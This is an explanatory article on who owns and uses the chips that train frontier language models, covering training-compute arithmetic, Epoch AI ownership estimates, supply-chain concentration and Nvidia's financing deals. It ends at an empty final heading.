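# Who controls AI compute: private ownership of the chips that train frontier language models

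## What is AI compute, and what does it mean to control it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Training the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini kept many thousands of these chips running in data centres for weeks or months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it.

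A few private firms own most of these chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet some companies that train frontier models (the most capable models of their time) own almost none of the chips they use for training, so "control" of compute can mean several things.

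### What an AI chip does

The central processor in a laptop has a few powerful cores, each good at working through varied instructions one after another. Running a neural network is a narrower task. The network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and running it means multiplying other numbers by those weights and adding up the results, billions of times. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once. The best-known chips of this kind are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips that drew images for video games. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

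Arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, so manufacturers place fast "high-bandwidth" memory right beside the processor. This memory is the most expensive component of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Designers have also gained speed by using less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate. The common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second.

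A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single multiplication or addition. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Chip speeds are usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. It is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and about half that, roughly 10^15, on the 16-bit numbers that developers have long used for training. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. A chip with twice the speed counts as two "H100-equivalents".

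An Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 at release, six times the price of the company's 2016 flagship, but it did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A current AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

### Why thousands of chips must work as one

Training sets the weights. The model processes a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each next token. The training program measures the errors, calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce them, and makes the changes. It repeats this with new batches through trillions of tokens.

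A single H100 would need nearly 4,000 years for the modest frontier-scale run in the worked example below, so developers divide each batch of text among many chips. Each chip calculates corrections to the weights from its share of the text, and the chips then pool their corrections over a network so that they all start the next step with the same weights. The model is also too big for one chip, because 200 billion weights at two bytes each take up 400 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which must pass intermediate results to one another within every step. A slow connection anywhere leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, so the same number of chips scattered across ordinary offices would be close to useless for the job.

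Frontier language models are trained on clusters, which are groups of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to run as a single system. Engineers pack the chips tightly because shorter connections are faster. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data centre without AI. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. A company that wants to train a large model therefore needs a specialised building, power supply and cooling plant as well as the chips.

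The cluster can be spread over more than one site. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Spreading out a training run lets a developer use spare electricity in more than one place, but it adds network links that can fail.

A developer also cannot easily make up for fewer chips by training for longer. Hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow during a training run, so a rival that starts later can finish with a better model. Epoch AI has modelled this trade-off, and its researchers think runs of more than a year are unlikely under present conditions.

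### How much compute a training run takes

A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic in a training run:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find the correction for each weight takes about twice as many operations, or another 4 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so for them the formula counts only those, called the "active" parameters.

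Take an illustrative model, not a real one, with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. Six times 2 × 10^11 times 4 × 10^13 comes to 4.8 × 10^25, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 manages 10^15 FLOP a second on paper but spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Assume that it achieves 40% of its top speed (its "utilisation"). Then:

- The run takes about 125 billion chip-seconds, or 35 million chip-hours.
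- Over 90 days, that means about 16,000 chips.
- At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the bill is about $70 million.

If utilisation falls to 30%, the number of chips needed and the cost both rise by a third. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, raising the cost of the same run from about $60 million to about $80 million. Customers who rented by the hour without a long contract paid between $2 and $12 an hour in 2026, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs. Buying the 16,000 chips at their release price would cost about $540 million, not including the building, the network or the electricity.

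Real frontier runs are now much larger than this example. The largest known, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twenty times as much, according to Epoch AI data that Our World in Data published in December 2026. Under the assumptions above, such a run would occupy about 300,000 H100s for 90 days and cost about $1.3 billion in rent. OpenAI needed fewer chips because it used newer, faster ones. Its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 flagship, on around 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days.

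Astra's training run is the largest known, but some company may well have completed a larger one already. Developers sometimes publish the FLOP of a run. When they do not, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's size and data, much as in the formula above. Otherwise it works from the hardware and the length of the run, guessing the utilisation, or as a last resort infers compute from the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives even the most confident estimates a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. For Astra, that would mean about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The margin for the least confident estimates is a factor of 31. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI counts as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading ones.

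### Training, experiments and inference

The 16,000 chips in the example would be a small part of a leading developer's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a hundred times as many. Even a training run on Astra's scale would leave most of that capacity free for other work.

Much of the rest goes to experiments. Researchers train small models to decide which design, data mix or training method to use in the final training run, and many of these trials produce nothing useful. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such work rather than to final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers.

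The compute needed for experiments can limit what a company is able to train. After the main training run on raw text, developers refine a model in a second stage called post-training, in which the model practises tasks and the training program reinforces successful attempts. Epoch AI believes that for GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a fairly small model, because doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. If so, OpenAI chose the model's size partly by how much compute it could spare for experiments, even though it had plenty of chips by other companies' standards.

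The remaining use is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or do work. The model only predicts during inference, so the compute needed falls to about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For the illustrative model that is 400 billion FLOP per token, which is little for one chip. But if a billion people each used a thousand tokens a day, inference would exceed the compute used for the whole training run in 120 days. OpenAI has about a billion users, and reported figures suggest that its compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and training combined.

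Inference makes different demands on a data centre from training. Requests are independent of each other, so a company can run many separate copies of a model in different places, each on a modest group of chips. According to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, these clusters need constant internet traffic to reach customers, whereas a training cluster typically reads data from local storage. Inference also depends more on memory and the links between chips, relative to raw arithmetic, and a count of H100-equivalents doesn't capture these. By one estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

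Still, many chips can do either kind of work, and a chip that is answering customers is not training anything. Somebody has to choose.

### Owning, operating, using and deciding

The chip owner holds legal title. It paid for the hardware, bears the loss if newer chips make it obsolete, and can sell the chips or choose who rents them. Operating the data centre is a separate job that involves keeping the power and cooling on, replacing broken parts and, if necessary, switching machines off. The user is the organisation whose programs run on the chips. The user's own management or someone above it may decide what the capacity is for, such as a new model, a round of experiments or more room for paying customers.

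Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, uses chips owned by its parent company, Google. Google designs TPUs, runs data centres and owns an enormous fleet of chips, which it divides between DeepMind, its other AI products and outside customers who rent them. DeepMind's researchers can choose their experiments, but Google decides how much computing capacity they get. Google does not publish how it divides the chips, which is the main reason Epoch AI can only give a wide range for DeepMind's compute.

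OpenAI rents virtually all the computing capacity it uses from cloud companies, and so does Anthropic, the developer of Claude, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's research vice-president told reporters that the company had pretrained Astra at a Stargate data centre in Texas, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stargate is OpenAI's name for its large data centre programme, but the developer of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a separate firm, Crusoe. OpenAI can train a model at a site that one company built, using chips that another company owns.

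A cloud company in this position can refuse a customer, but it learns little about what the customer is doing. According to Heim and colleagues, a data centre operator can typically observe how many chips of which type a customer uses, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The operator might guess from this whether the customer is training a model or serving one, but it cannot see the training data or the model's purpose.

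Firms also hold several of these positions at once. SpaceX trains its Grok models in data centres it has built rapidly, and rents some of the capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Google is a tenant in that arrangement, but it also rents its own capacity to other developers as a cloud supplier.

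## Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so all figures for who holds them are estimates. The most complete come from two Epoch AI datasets, one covering chip owners and the other chip users. By their estimates, Google owns the most chips by a wide margin. OpenAI probably used the most at the end of 2025, though it owns virtually none of the chips it uses.

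### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs supplied almost 4 million of those, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Meta and Microsoft also design some chips, but in far smaller numbers than Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI doesn't count them.

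Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the same 71% estimate for this finding, though the finding's title says only "over two-thirds". The share depends on the world total, which Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An error of that size can change the five companies' share by about 3 percentage points, since 14.2 million H100-equivalents are 71% of 20 million but 68% of 21 million.

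Epoch AI produces these figures by estimating how many chips each maker sold, mostly from the maker's revenue and the average price of a chip, and then dividing the chips among buyers. It assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group.

Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign to owners. Nvidia tells investors that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data centre revenue in most quarters. Outside analysts have estimated each company's share, and their figures imply that Microsoft accounted for around 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024, about twice as much as Meta. Epoch AI starts from those estimates and adjusts them where other evidence disagrees. For 2025 it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia chips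 would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during a building boom. It also allows for discounts, since if the biggest customers pay 5 to 10% less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys 3 to 6% more chips than it would at the average price.

The five companies' combined share is therefore more certain than the split between them. Nvidia's own statements establish the total fairly well, but much of the evidence for the split comes from analysts' work from 2024 and early 2025.

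Epoch AI also defines ownership more loosely than legal title. It assigns chips to the technology company that controls them, even where outside investors own part of the asset, as at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in the Memphis area. It counts chips that a developer rents as the cloud company's.

"Other" is what remains after Epoch AI assigns all the chips it can. Much of it probably belongs to neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI tracks the largest neocloud, CoreWeave, on its own and estimates that it had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including some not yet installed. That was more than SpaceX's AI division owned. The rest of "Other" includes businesses that buy chips for their own models and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Tesla, which trains self-driving software, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September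 2025.

Governments own little of this capacity. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support to build national capacity. Even in these projects, companies rather than states seem to own most of the chips.

Anthropic, a large renter of chips, is about to become an owner. It has ordered $21 billion of Google's newest TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and sells them. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of these chips for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. Each is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, so together they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more computing power than CoreWeave's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

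### The users

The second dataset covers five developers and counts everything they use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
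| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI research division, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The dataset's technical documentation has a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

These estimates vary in quality. OpenAI has disclosed the electric power capacity of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI converts that into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, close to the figure in the table. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. DeepMind's range is wide because its share of Google's working chips could plausibly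 have been anything from a third to two-thirds. The first two rows could easily be in the opposite order.

A company that owns many chips doesn't necessarily have the best-equipped AI lab. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used in total, but its lab probably had little more than half as much compute as OpenAI. Meta used much of its remaining compute to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

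The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's AI compute depends on how many of the chips sold were running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year.

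Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works through the possibilities. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a typical chip takes one quarter of a year to start work, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million. The five developers' share is then:

- 31% of all chips sold
- 38% of running chips with a one-quarter delay
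- 51% of running chips with a two-quarter delay

The last figure is a little too high, because a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta, and so at their labs. With Epoch AI's own adjustment for a two-quarter delay, the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million and their share to 47%. The first figure is too low, because it compares chips in use with a total that includes chips still in transit or storage. A reasonable central guess is about 40%.

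That guess probably leaves out the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which OpenAI doesn't control and probably didn't include in its disclosure. Epoch AI puts that capacity at up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, which would add nearly 3 percentage points to the middle figure.

So the best-known AI developers were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest had other uses. Google and Meta run large neural networks to rank content and target advertising, and they credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other chips generate images, video and speech, or serve biology and robotics. Epoch AI has not attempted a full breakdown, so the relative sizes of these uses are uncertain.

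### The split between countries

According to Epoch AI's newest figures, published in October 2026, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71%, but it measures where chips go rather than who owns them, and American companies also run data centres abroad.

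The country estimates come from customs records, which are informative because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most countries have to import them. The gap between the United States and China is still widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips, and American export controls restrict what they can buy.

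In an older estimate from May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share at 15%, based on computing clusters rather than trade records.

The ownership dataset, by contrast, gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the four largest hyperscalers. That figure covers only official purchases. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to about 9%, close to the customs-based figure. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

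"China" in the ownership data means companies based in mainland China, and does not imply that the government owns the chips. Epoch AI has not estimated how many each company owns. It finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after official Nvidia shipments paused. Worldwide, however, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

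### Could two developers take most of the rest?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026, and their share was growing. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If both developers grew at OpenAI's rate from a combined share of 20%, and the world's stock kept tripling each year, their share would grow by a third every year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five.

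Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the result is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. Newer data suggest that the world total may grow more slowly than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the total stock would eventually grow at about the same rate. If the two developers' computing power still quadrupled every year, they would reach 40% of the world total in about a year and a half and 80% in three years.

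It is harder to say whether they can keep quadrupling their compute. Epoch AI has no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but the evidence so far points to rapid growth. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. One of the Amazon campuses it uses also grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. These two additions alone equal 40% of Anthropic's estimated capacity in December 2025.

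Other developers were expanding too. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and about 1.1 million of them remained for its own models after the Colossus 1 deal. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 of those from October. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The third-quarter shipments equalled about half the TPU capacity that Google owned at the end of 2025.

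The forecast also assumes that chip owners would let the two developers have the capacity. Google and Meta own much of it, can use it profitably themselves, and have labs that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers would also have to outbid other cloud customers. They may be able to afford that, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the two developers are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026.

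If they did come to use most of the world's AI compute, their compute could no longer grow faster than the total. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI itself begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

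## Why do private firms own them?

Public bodies still held most of the computing power in AI supercomputers in 2019. Epoch AI says government and academic laboratories ran many of the early leading machines, including Summit, which belonged to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Industry's share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

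The total capacity owned by governments and universities grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. These figures are rough, since *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the underlying dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance. Companies have more reason than public laboratories to keep their clusters secret, so most of the missing machines are probably private, and the true private share may be higher than 80%.

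The chips began as a commercial product. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia credits the scale of the gaming market with helping it carry its GPU designs into scientific computing and then AI. Sales to gamers paid for much of the early engineering. Before they had many GPUs, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had built large data centres for their own services and for customers who rented ordinary servers. They could add the new chips to a business that already had land, power contracts and paying customers, while a public laboratory usually has to win a separate budget for each new machine.

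### From the designer to the data centre

A government that wants AI chips has to buy them from a chain of private companies, and at several steps it has almost no choice of supplier. Nvidia designs its chips with specialised software but has no chip factories, so the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into a working unit, a step called advanced packaging. Server assemblers build the finished chips into racks for data centres.

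Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …**

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Where a data source lumps the small firms together, Akimitsu adds nothing for them, so the results are minimums. For instance, TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging gives a score of at least 90², or 8,100.

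| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | Not available |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | 92% (Taiwan) | Not available |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

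Most of these figures come from market research on 2025. The firm with 86% of AI chips is Nvidia, and that figure is more likely its share of sales than of computing power, because Google's TPUs alone made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The packaging figure depends on a narrow definition of the market, since Akimitsu equates advanced packaging with CoWoS, which is TSMC's own process. The cloud figure covers revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including revenue unrelated to AI.

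Even so, the makers of AI chips are clearly more concentrated than the owners. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta a little over a tenth. Those estimates put the HHI for ownership below 1,800, however the rest of the hyperscalers' share is divided among Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

The makers are commercial companies largely because they need customers far beyond AI to pay for their factories and tools. TSMC makes processors for phones and laptops, and the memory firms sell to nearly every electronics maker. Those sales paid for production lines that no public or private AI budget could have justified ten years ago. A state that wanted to own the whole supply chain would have to reproduce all of it.

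Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Nvidia's prices give them a strong reason to. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it spends roughly $25 to make what it sells for $100. A cloud company that could get equivalent chips made at Nvidia's cost would get up to four times as many for its money, before paying for design work and partners such as Broadcom. Its chips would still need the same scarce memory and packaging.

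States have a strong position earlier in the chip supply chain. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal chipmakers need in small amounts, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that a shortage of such an input threatens the chip industry, while a price rise does not. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only 0.1% to the total, but the chip can't be made without it. A rise in the price of memory does matter, because memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip.

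### How makers divide scarce chips

Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it could not get everything it needed to meet demand. In a shortage, a buyer gains by committing early. That month, Nvidia (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028. Such commitments let Nvidia reserve parts and factory capacity, but few organisations can promise to take that many chips over two years.

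Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026, mainly for memory, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By late October the total had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That equals more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at the October quarter's rate. Nvidia reports supply and capacity as a single sum, so outsiders cannot see how much of it reserves packaging lines at TSMC, which rival chip designers then cannot use.

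A large company with strong credit can get chips on easier payment terms than a small one. Nvidia has given some of its largest customers with good credit ratings longer to pay, although sellers of scarce goods often demand payment in advance. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in a single quarter.

For customers with weaker finances, Nvidia has begun to supply the finance as well as the chips. It held equity investments of $99 billion in July 2026 and had promised another $25 billion, with a focus on AI developers and on firms that finance data centres. It has also introduced a new kind of contract for selected neoclouds:

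1. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment up front.
2. Nvidia promises to rent the capacity, typically for six years.
3. If other customers offer more, the neocloud can rent to them instead, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks. Nvidia may also take a share of the revenue.
4. If no other customers come, Nvidia has to pay for the capacity itself.

These promises stood at $36 billion in July.

In the largest single arrangement, SB Energy is building a data centre campus in Ohio and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia has agreed to cover part of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI fails to pay. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in exchange to use only Nvidia equipment there, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that it could earn $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of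 equipment on the site. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the data centres open, starting in 2028 at the earliest, and ends if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

Nvidia's own filings show that it chooses certain buyers for financial help, and that at least one of them has agreed to keep rival chips off a very large site. It is less clear whether Nvidia also moves friendly customers up the queue for chips. Competition authorities in China, South Korea, Britain, the EU and the US have asked about its "efforts to allocate supply", among many other matters, but their requests do not establish that Nvidia favoured anyone.

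Broadcom has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The normal interest rate is 9% a year, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so every $1 billion of deferred rent grows by about $93 million in the first year. The contract also refers to an equipment lease. If that lease covers the TPUs that Anthropic ordered from Broadcom, Anthropic may use those chips without legally owning them.

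### Where the money comes from

Nvidia told investors in August that it expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. These sums include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimated AI capital spending across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output.

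Public computing budgets are much smaller. The US Department of Energy's contract for Frontier, which became the world's fastest scientific supercomputer in 2022, was worth a little over $600 million. The five hyperscalers invest that much in about seven hours at their 2026 rate.

The hyperscalers can pay for much of this spending from the profits of older businesses such as advertising, online retail and office software. But Epoch AI finds that capital spending now takes most of their operating profit, which leaves them less room to increase it without borrowing.

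Neoclouds have no such profits, so they borrow against the chips. An H100 that cost $34,000 and rents for $2 an hour brings in about $17,500 a year if it never sits idle. At that rate it takes nearly two years to earn back its price, not counting electricity, the building or interest. If the rent falls to $1, it takes nearly four years, and by then newer chips will have reduced its resale value. A lender with a claim only on the chips could lose heavily.

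A long customer contract reduces that risk. If a large company has committed to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity, the lender can treat those payments as collateral too. The loan then depends more on the customer's credit than on the neocloud's. Nvidia says in its August report that AI clouds and developers have plenty of demand but currently lack both long-term contracts and investment-grade credit. Nvidia has signed preliminary agreements with large investors who aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. For some projects, it may promise support if used equipment is worth less than expected.

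These arrangements make chipmakers, clouds and developers financially dependent on one another. Nvidia estimates that a meaningful part of its revenue came indirectly from one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, renting from Nvidia's customers. If a developer of that size cut its spending, the cloud companies would lose rent, Nvidia would lose sales, and Nvidia's investments and guarantees would be at risk. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November.

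AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, although Nvidia's sales kept growing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, 20% more than in the previous quarter.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, 12% more than in the quarter before. But that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%. Nvidia beat its previous forecast by 7%, so the slowdown may be smaller. It also expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72%, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing for the following year.

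### Could someone else have owned them?

Large technology companies can keep chips busy with many kinds of work. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. Meta divided its compute about evenly between frontier AI and its recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. When a training run ends, these companies can move the chips to other work, whereas a company that only trains models has to find a use for them or pay for idle machines. Large owners also get discounts and can spread the cost of designing a chip over millions of units.

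These advantages help explain why Google owns more chips than any developer that rents. But they do not appear decisive, because Nvidia's sales to other customers are growing faster than its sales to hyperscalers. Its quarterly data centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers rose 195% in the year to October 2026, to $47.5 billion. The published totals imply that revenue from hyperscalers rose by about 70%, to $60.1 billion. Some of the chips sold to other customers still serve hyperscalers, which rent them from neoclouds, and Nvidia gave some of the smaller buyers financial support. So a firm without a hyperscaler's size can own chips on a large scale if somebody will finance it.

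Access to capital explains much about which companies own chips. Nvidia expects its large cloud customers to secure land and power without its help, but says that many AI developers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support. These developers have to rent chips or accept a supplier's money on the supplier's terms.

The US government can borrow far more than any technology company, and at lower interest rates, so access to capital does not explain why companies rather than governments own the chips. Public buyers have trouble keeping pace with private ones. The Department of Energy announced its contract for the Frontier supercomputer in 2019, and the machine topped the world rankings three years later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of leading private AI supercomputers has grown 2.7-fold a year, or about twenty-fold over three years. A machine that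 a public laboratory specifies three years in advance may therefore be far behind when it opens. But private data centres also take years to plan, and the growth rates alone do not show whether public buyers lag because of slow procurement or small budgets.

Policy choice is probably the main reason for the divide between public and private ownership. Governments bought leading machines when they thought science or defence required them. They have not decided to match private spending on AI, and where they want national capacity they often support companies that will own it, as in most of the "sovereign AI" projects that Nvidia supplies. A government with enough money and determination could place a very large order, but it would still have to wait for memory and chip packaging like every other buyer.

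### Who bears the losses if demand falls?

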